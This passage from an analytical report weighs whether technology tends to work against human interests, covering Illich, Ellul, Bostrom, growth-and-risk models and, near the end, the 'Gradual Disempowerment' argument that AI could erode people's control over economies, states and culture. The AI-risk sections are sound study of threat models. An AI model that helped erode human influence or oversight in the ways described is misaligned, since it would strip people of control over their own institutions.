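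Commercial incentives still give us a reason to expect the side effects of products to lean towards harm. A company that discovers a second benefit for buyers can advertise it and charge for it, but it gains nothing by mentioning a harm to other people. The effects left out of the price will therefore include a disproportionate number of harms. This argument doesn't require anything to have been tuned, but it does depend on the rules, because companies that had to pay for the harms would have as much reason to look for them as for the benefits.

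### Whether anything makes up the loss

The geographer Jared Diamond states the last premise in its boldest form. In a passage that Resilience's *The revolution will not be blogged, either* quotes, he writes that all our current problems are unintended consequences of existing technology, and that twentieth-century technology created difficult problems faster than it solved old ones.

The first of these statements is false. Malaria is far older than any modern technology and still kills around 600,000 people a year. The second depends on how one counts problems. A tally gives the eradication of smallpox, a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, the same weight as any nuisance that a new gadget creates.

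A subtler version of the argument appears in *Why Things Bite Back*, a review of Tenner's book in the London Review of Books. Technology is good at solving acute, well-defined problems, but the solution may leave a diffuse, chronic one that no single invention can fix. This is often true, and the chronic problem is often better than the acute one. Before doctors began using insulin in 1922, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. Insulin turned the disease into a lifelong condition that needs daily treatment. Many more people now live with diabetes as a result, which is a gain.

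In the western Netherlands, each solution led to another problem for about a thousand years. Medieval farmers drained peat marshes to grow crops. Drained peat shrinks and rots, so the land sank by about a metre a century, and people had to build dikes and, from 1408, windmills to pump the water out. They also dug up peat for fuel, which left lakes that flooded the surrounding land. In 1836 a storm drove water from one lake to the gates of Amsterdam. Engineers later drained that lake with steam pumps, and the city's airport now stands on its bed. The pumping can never stop, yet the region is among the richest and safest places in the world.

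The long rise in life expectancy counts against the premise that the harmful side effects of technology as a whole go uncompensated. The Consilience Project expects correction to fail because companies lobby legislators, officials take jobs in the industries they regulate, and the law can't keep pace with invention. These obstacles are serious, but the first two are features of particular political systems, and the recovery of the ozone layer is a case where correction is working.

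### When people change their goals to suit the technology

The four premises assume that people's values stay the same while technology changes the world around them. Some older critics thought the values change too. If they are right, people could lose something important without missing it, so nobody would demand a correction.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used *technique* to mean every rational method for making an activity more efficient, from machines to advertising and management. Matlack's *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014) explains that Ellul thought technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies. Using a particular technique well would therefore make little difference. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* quotes his argument that each technique makes sense only as part of the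 whole system, so the only adequate response is a complete change of habits or values.

This is close to the inherence claim. Ellul accepted that people think and decide at every step, but he believed they had come to judge every option by its efficiency. He argued that someone who always picks the most efficient method isn't really choosing, since a machine could do the same. EBSCO notes that some critics think he underestimated people's ability to understand and overcome the problem. His theory is also hard to test, because if a government restricts a dangerous chemical, a follower of Ellul can say that regulation is another technique.

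In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner makes the more specific claim that people adjust their ends to match the available means, which he calls *reverse adaptation*. One of his examples is the multiple-choice tests that American students took to enter college. The tests didn't measure writing, and an official of the organisation that set them reported that teachers had warned schools would stop valuing it. In an ordinary case of Goodhart's law, teachers neglect writing but still wish their pupils could write, whereas in reverse adaptation they come to think of education as whatever the test measures. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a similar process *value capture*, a term that Neth discusses.

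Winner also describes how large organisations make society's goals fit their own needs. They control their markets, influence their regulators, look for new missions when the old ones end, create demand through advertising, and announce crises that only their own growth can solve. His clearest example is the power companies of the 1970s, which warned of an energy shortage while advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity.

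These patterns are common but often fail. Winner's examples of organisations in search of a mission include NASA after the Moon landings, the American supersonic airliner and a missile-defence project. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Congress stopped paying for the airliner in 1971, and the army closed its only missile-defence site in 1976. Winner himself says the patterns are not universal.

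Whether a change of goals is a loss depends on what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what you want, people who have come to want what they can get may be doing fine. But they may have lost a great deal if some things, such as friendship or good writing, are good for people whether or not they want them. Technology can also raise people's standards. Parents once saw a child's death from diphtheria as fate, but now they regard it as a scandal because a vaccine can prevent it.

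### Illich and the speed of the car

The social critic Ivan Illich argued that a tool can defeat its own purpose once people use too much of it. *Energy and Equity* (Illich, 1973) applies this to transport. Illich accepts that motors help a society up to a point, but believes that once vehicles go faster than about 15 miles per hour, transport takes more of people's time than it saves.

His best-known evidence is a calculation of the car's true speed. It counts the time a driver spends earning the money for the car as part of the journey:

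true speed = miles travelled / (hours spent on travel + yearly cost of the car / hourly pay)

Illich estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car. This covered driving, sitting in traffic and parking, as well as working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. He travelled 7,500 miles a year, which works out at about 4.7 miles per hour of total time, hardly faster than walking.

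The method is sensible, but 1,600 hours seems far too many. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours. That leaves 1,300 hours for parking and earning the money, or about two thirds of a 2,000-hour working year. American households now spend only about a sixth of their budgets on transport. If paying for the car took a fifth of the driver's working year, the total would be 700 hours and the true speed about 11 miles per hour, which is much faster than walking but not much faster than a bicycle, which Illich recommended. The calculation also leaves out the car's other uses, such as carrying shopping or people who can't walk far.

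More importantly, Illich argues that cars create the distances they are needed to cover. As more people drive, shops and hospitals move further apart, and people without cars can no longer reach them. He calls this a *radical monopoly*, meaning that an industrial product has become the only practical way to meet a need that people used to meet for themselves. This resembles a collective trap, because each driver makes life harder for people who don't drive.

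Research from the 1970s onwards partly supports Illich. The transport analyst Yacov Zahavi found that people in very different cities spent a little over an hour a day travelling, and that they used faster transport mainly to go further, so speed doesn't save much time. But his finding also suggests that Illich was wrong to think travel takes up more and more of the day. The extra distance may lead to a better job or just to a more distant supermarket. Illich offers little evidence for a threshold at 15 miles per hour, and admits that little research existed.

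Illich's argument resembles the extremal mechanism, in which a proxy serves the goal until people push it too far. It doesn't support the inherence claim, because he thinks technology below the threshold does good. He believes that high energy use will damage any society, capitalist or socialist, but that how far to limit it is "a matter of politics".

### Could societies choose differently?

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The opposing view, *social shaping*, is that people's choices and interests determine which technologies succeed and what form they take. Harkness defends social shaping. She accepts that technology changes how people live but argues that it develops in response to what they want. On her account, social media feeds are so personal because people already craved recognition as individuals.

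The bicycle was also the subject of Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's classic 1984 study of social shaping. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s suited athletic young men, who enjoyed the danger. Many women and older riders found it unsafe, and manufacturers tried various designs to attract them. Air-filled tyres began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders who used them started winning. By the end of the 1890s, the low bicycle with two equal wheels had become standard. Engineering alone did not make this outcome inevitable, because people disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

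Differences between countries are stronger evidence. The Dutch can afford cars as easily as most Americans can, yet they make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, compared with about 1% in the United States. Dutch cycling declined steeply until the 1970s, when parents protested against the number of children dying on the roads and governments began building separate cycle paths. Planning decisions were therefore partly responsible for Illich's radical monopoly, and a rich country could reverse some of it.

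Choosing how a technology develops does become harder with time. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that society shapes a technological system most when the system is young, and that a mature system, with its factories and trained workers, does more to shape society. His argument, which is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma, makes both camps partly right and gives people a reason to consider side effects early.

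### Dealing with side effects in advance

The Consilience Project wants developers to *internalise* externalities, which means preventing a technology's harms to others, or bearing their cost, before releasing it. It says developers should first ask whether they could remove the cause of the problem or use an existing tool. If they need something new, they should carry out *yellow teaming*, a review of the product's effects beyond its intended purpose. Reviewers would ask what materials the product needs, who gains power from it, what its users will do less of, and how competitors will respond. For the most dangerous technologies, the Project wants the law to require proof of safety before release.

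These methods would probably have worked well against leaded petrol. One of the essay's review questions is whether a product contains substances already known to harm living things, as leaded petrol obviously did in 1922. CFCs would have passed the same test in 1930. Reviewers use simplified models too, so they will miss what nobody yet knows. The essay acknowledges that people are unlikely ever to understand all the effects of their tools, and it asks developers to internalise externalities only "as far as reasonably possible".

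This remedy is consistent with calling the problem inherent if "inherent" means only that some side effects will be unexpected. Developers can accept that and still reduce the damage, just as doctors can treat patients without expecting to abolish disease. But no remedy could work if the inherence claim were true, so the essay is best read as making only the tendency claim.

Voluntary reviews would mostly put careful firms at a competitive disadvantage, so the remedy needs laws that bind every firm. But the essay also says that money controls the law, at least in the United States, and it therefore calls for limits on lobbying and campaign finance. This makes the technical methods depend on a political reform that the essay describes only briefly.

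The remedy could have side effects of its own. The essay confidently claims that farming without pesticides and synthetic fertiliser would improve health, soil and even people's ability to cooperate. It presents these benefits as following from one another and barely mentions lower yields or the extra land that farmers might need. Sri Lanka's government had also expected healthier food and soil when it imposed its sudden fertiliser ban, though that ban was much cruder than anything the essay proposes.

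## Whether growing power and automation change the answer

By most measures technology has made people better off, and societies have repaired some of its worst side effects. There are two main reasons to doubt that this will continue. Technology may become so powerful that a single mistake could not be repaired. And economies and governments may have served people largely because they needed people's work, and AI could end that need.

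### Mistakes that nobody can repair

The first worry goes back at least to von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?* He argued that the industrial revolution had a safety margin because faster machines and communications mostly led people to do things over a larger area, so there was always new territory to absorb the tensions. By the 1950s that area had grown to nearly the whole planet, but people reacted no faster than before. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons could now decide a war before the other side could work out a defence.

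Von Neumann called this crisis "inherent" in technology's relation to geography and politics, and he thought nobody could separate the dangerous techniques from the useful ones. His view resembles the inherence claim, but he also thought that technologies were always beneficial, directly or indirectly, and that people could probably avoid disaster by making a long series of small, correct decisions.

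He expected the crisis to become far worse by 1980, but there has been no nuclear war. This is only moderately reassuring, because if the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the world would still have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The record makes a risk of 10% a year very unlikely, but it can't rule out 1%.

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of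 more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce, but physicists could not have known this before they studied the problem. Some of his other cases do not require anyone to intend harm. If the climate were much more sensitive to carbon dioxide, people could have devastated the world just by heating their homes and driving to work. His remedies are much stronger policing and global governance, which could be dangerous if misused.

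Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks whether science will discover a *recipe for ruin*, a procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage. Such a recipe would be dangerous mainly because so many people could follow it. Suppose one person in 100 million would use it in any given year. If only 1,000 specialists could follow it, someone would use it about once in 100,000 years. If all 8 billion people could, about 80 would use it every year.

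Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen, a physicist by training, thinks people will probably find one if discovery continues under existing institutions, but he presents this as an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail. He does show that experts can be badly surprised, with the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and said the atomic bomb would never go off.

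The later history of the atomic bomb is more encouraging. The Soviet Union copied it within four years, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons now, because the materials are hard to make. Quillette's essay on the innovation trap warns that AI models are much easier to copy.

A discovery can also be a recipe for ruin in some surroundings and not in others. For example, a germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one. Further progress can change the surroundings and so make some recipes harmless. Nielsen worries most about *dominant* recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings. The only protection might be to stop research that leads to them.

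If Bostrom and Nielsen are right, their arguments support the claim that technological progress tends to diverge from human interests, with most of the harm still to come. Both argue that the danger depends on how the world is governed. For the divergence to be inherent, there would have to be a dominant recipe that every technological society eventually discovers and none can suppress, and nobody has shown that one exists.

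The danger also does not depend on Goodhart's law, since a doomsday cult that uses a weapon is not pursuing a poor measure of what people value. Proxies such as sales or military strength matter earlier, because competition for them may lead to funding for dangerous research that nobody would choose for its benefits alone.

### Whether growth can buy safety

If technology is dangerous, slowing it down seems the obvious response. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this would often increase the danger. They study the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that human activity causes extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, then

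chance of long-term survival = e^(−X)

Suppose technology stopped at a level where civilisation had a 0.1% chance of ending each year. Civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. But if further progress led to a safe level, getting there faster would reduce the total risk. At the same yearly risk, the total would be about 10% if the transition took 100 years and about 5% if it took 50.

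This doesn't show that safety lies ahead. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on it or by agreeing not to do some profitable things. The simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and give up the other half for safety, the hazard rate falls to 2 × (½)² = ½ of what it was.

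Richer people also have more reason to make this choice, because each extra purchase adds less to their lives and the lives they could lose become more valuable. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution.

In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some inputs to produce today's hazard rate and the date of the peak. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

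The result depends on several assumptions. One is that people can reduce the hazard rate while keeping their standard of living once they are rich enough, which requires β to be greater than α. A dominant recipe for ruin could make this impossible, however rich people become.

Long-term survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also depends on extra consumption losing its value quickly enough. Economists describe this with a number, γ, which is higher when each extra dollar matters less to someone already rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain in their model, even under the best policy.

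The source of the risk matters too. The danger considered so far comes from having a technology, so it lasts as long as the technology does. If the danger comes instead from the first experiment with each new technology, going faster may only make the same experiments happen sooner. Speed could then make no difference to the overall risk, and stopping development altogether would be safest.

The most doubtful assumption is that governments respond sensibly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. After accounting for how effective the spending might be, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk alone is justified in most of his scenarios.

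The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or about 0.0001% of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly underestimates the true effort, because it leaves out regulation and work that also serves other purposes. But even 1,000 times as much would be only about 0.1% of output.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem consistent with richer societies giving safety more weight, and people buy more health care as they grow richer. But a patient gets most of the benefit of their own treatment, whereas protection against a global catastrophe helps everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others.

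Rivalry makes this worse. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early version of the model, objected that countries, however rich, pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that a lack of coordination could keep the hazard rate from falling.

According to a forum *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad also objected that the early model tied risk to consumption, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard rate depend on technology, which they believe answers his objection. It does, but it doesn't answer the objection about rivalry.

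### How much risk would be worth taking

Even a beneficial technology can be a bad gamble. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ≤ growth rate / yearly risk

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of average consumption. In the United States it is about 6, while 10% divided by 1% is 10, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10. The table shows how much this depends on γ.

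| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever γ is correct. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the lesson is that the answer depends heavily on things nobody knows. Poorer people would also accept more risk than richer people because extra income matters more to them, so one answer may not suit everyone.

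Longer lives change the result because, unlike extra consumption, they don't quickly lose their value. In a later presentation, Jones (2025) calculates that even with γ at 3, people would accept a one-time 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates. He reasons that each person can die of cancer or of AI, and only the total risk matters. Someone who also cares whether humanity continues would probably accept only a much lower risk.

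### Building the protection first

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth applies to technology as a whole, but they acknowledge that it may be safer to speed up vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer germs. Bostrom calls this approach *differential technological development*, which means delaying dangerous technologies and bringing forward the ones that protect against them. In this report's terms, it deliberately changes the direction of innovation.

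The order of inventions can matter a great deal. Nielsen gives the example of whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after many countries have long-range missiles. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that even a few years of differential development could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the economy.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably tell which technologies are protective. Von Neumann thought any attempt to find automatically safe channels for progress would end in frustration. Nielsen points out that technologies that enhance human intelligence might help people resist a hostile AI, but might also give them new ways to harm one another. Even a purely defensive technology can be dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country with good defences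 might be more willing to strike first.

These examples show that sorting technologies is hard, but some cases are fairly clear. Testing sewage for new diseases gives early warning of an outbreak and would be of little use to an attacker. Markets are likely to underfund such work because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, so there is a good case for public money. Delaying dangerous technologies, the other half of the proposal, is much harder because a country that does so alone may fall behind its rivals.

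### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose control of their future without a catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. If AI can do what people do, that protection weakens. Their argument would apply even if AI improved gradually and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

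People get most of their spending money from work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms sell coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay because other firms need their labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and workers moved to others, but AI may be able to do the new tasks too. Firms that insist on human decisions could lose to faster rivals, and people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would be little reassurance.

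States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. It also meant that police and soldiers could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. If a government collected most of its taxes from AI companies and used machines for policing, it would lose much less by ignoring its voters.

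Culture has depended on people to pass it on. When a belief ruined the community that held it, the belief tended to disappear too, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems come to write, choose and spread most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could last without a healthy community to support them. Ideas could also change too fast for people to learn which ones to resist.

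These systems can keep each other in check, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that an industry can also influence the government. Tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same. Fixing a problem in one system can also worsen a problem in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the government just as they were losing their influence over it.

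The argument about automation is closer to Goodhart's law than the argument about catastrophes, because it resembles the causal mechanism. Profit and people's welfare have risen together partly because both depended on people's work. If AI does that work, profit can keep rising even if welfare doesn't, although firms still pursue the same measure.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people receive all the income today. If the economy grows 20-fold and their share falls to 10%, they have twice as much income as before but direct only a tenth of the spending. If their share falls to 2% instead, they have 60% less income than before. Even with twice the income, they could become poorer in practice if AI companies bid up the price of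 land and energy.

### Ownership, votes and AI representatives

The most common objection is that people don't need to work if they own assets. Retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions, and everyone could hold shares in the companies that use AI. Some critics add that people are unlikely to give AI systems property rights before they trust them, so the companies would still have human owners.

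David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answers in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Another author doubts that ordinary investors could keep a stake in such a fast-changing economy, or that property rights would stay secure.

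The aristocracy is good evidence that owners can lose influence, but many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so it does little to show that owners end up destitute. The comparison with retired people also has a weakness. Workers respect pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and neither reason would apply to AI systems.

People could also use their votes to make governments share the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would still influence governments that no longer needed voters. The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes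 from. But the comparison is limited, because oil-rich states still need people to serve in their police and armies.

A third proposal is to give everyone an AI representative that bargains and argues on their behalf. The paper recommends developing these. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, one of the paper's authors hopes they would help but doesn't think they would be enough, because companies and states would also have AI representatives, probably with far more computing power. The author adds that economic solutions usually ignore where people's preferences come from. If other AI systems had shaped what a person wanted, a representative that faithfully pursued those wants would be little protection.

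Other critics question whether the argument describes a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts the point about culture, but treats the paper mainly as a useful way to think about the familiar risks that AI systems won't do what people want and that a few people will gain too much power. One of the *Gradual Disempowerment* authors replied that people in general could lose influence even if AI systems did what their developers wanted. He would agree with the critics only if "aligned" AI meant something much stronger, such as AI that did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Whether the danger is separate matters for choosing remedies, but most people would lose their influence either way.

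It is also uncertain how far AI has to advance before the argument applies. The programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study, for example, still had to review code and decide what to publish. Such bottlenecks give people some bargaining power while they last, but firms have a strong incentive to remove them.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument, if correct, supports the tendency claim. Relative disempowerment would mean that progress served people much worse than it could, and absolute disempowerment would leave them worse off than before. The argument doesn't support the inherence claim, because Kulveit and colleagues think people can still change course. They propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They admit that nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process, and that a country which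 limited AI on its own could fall behind those that didn't.
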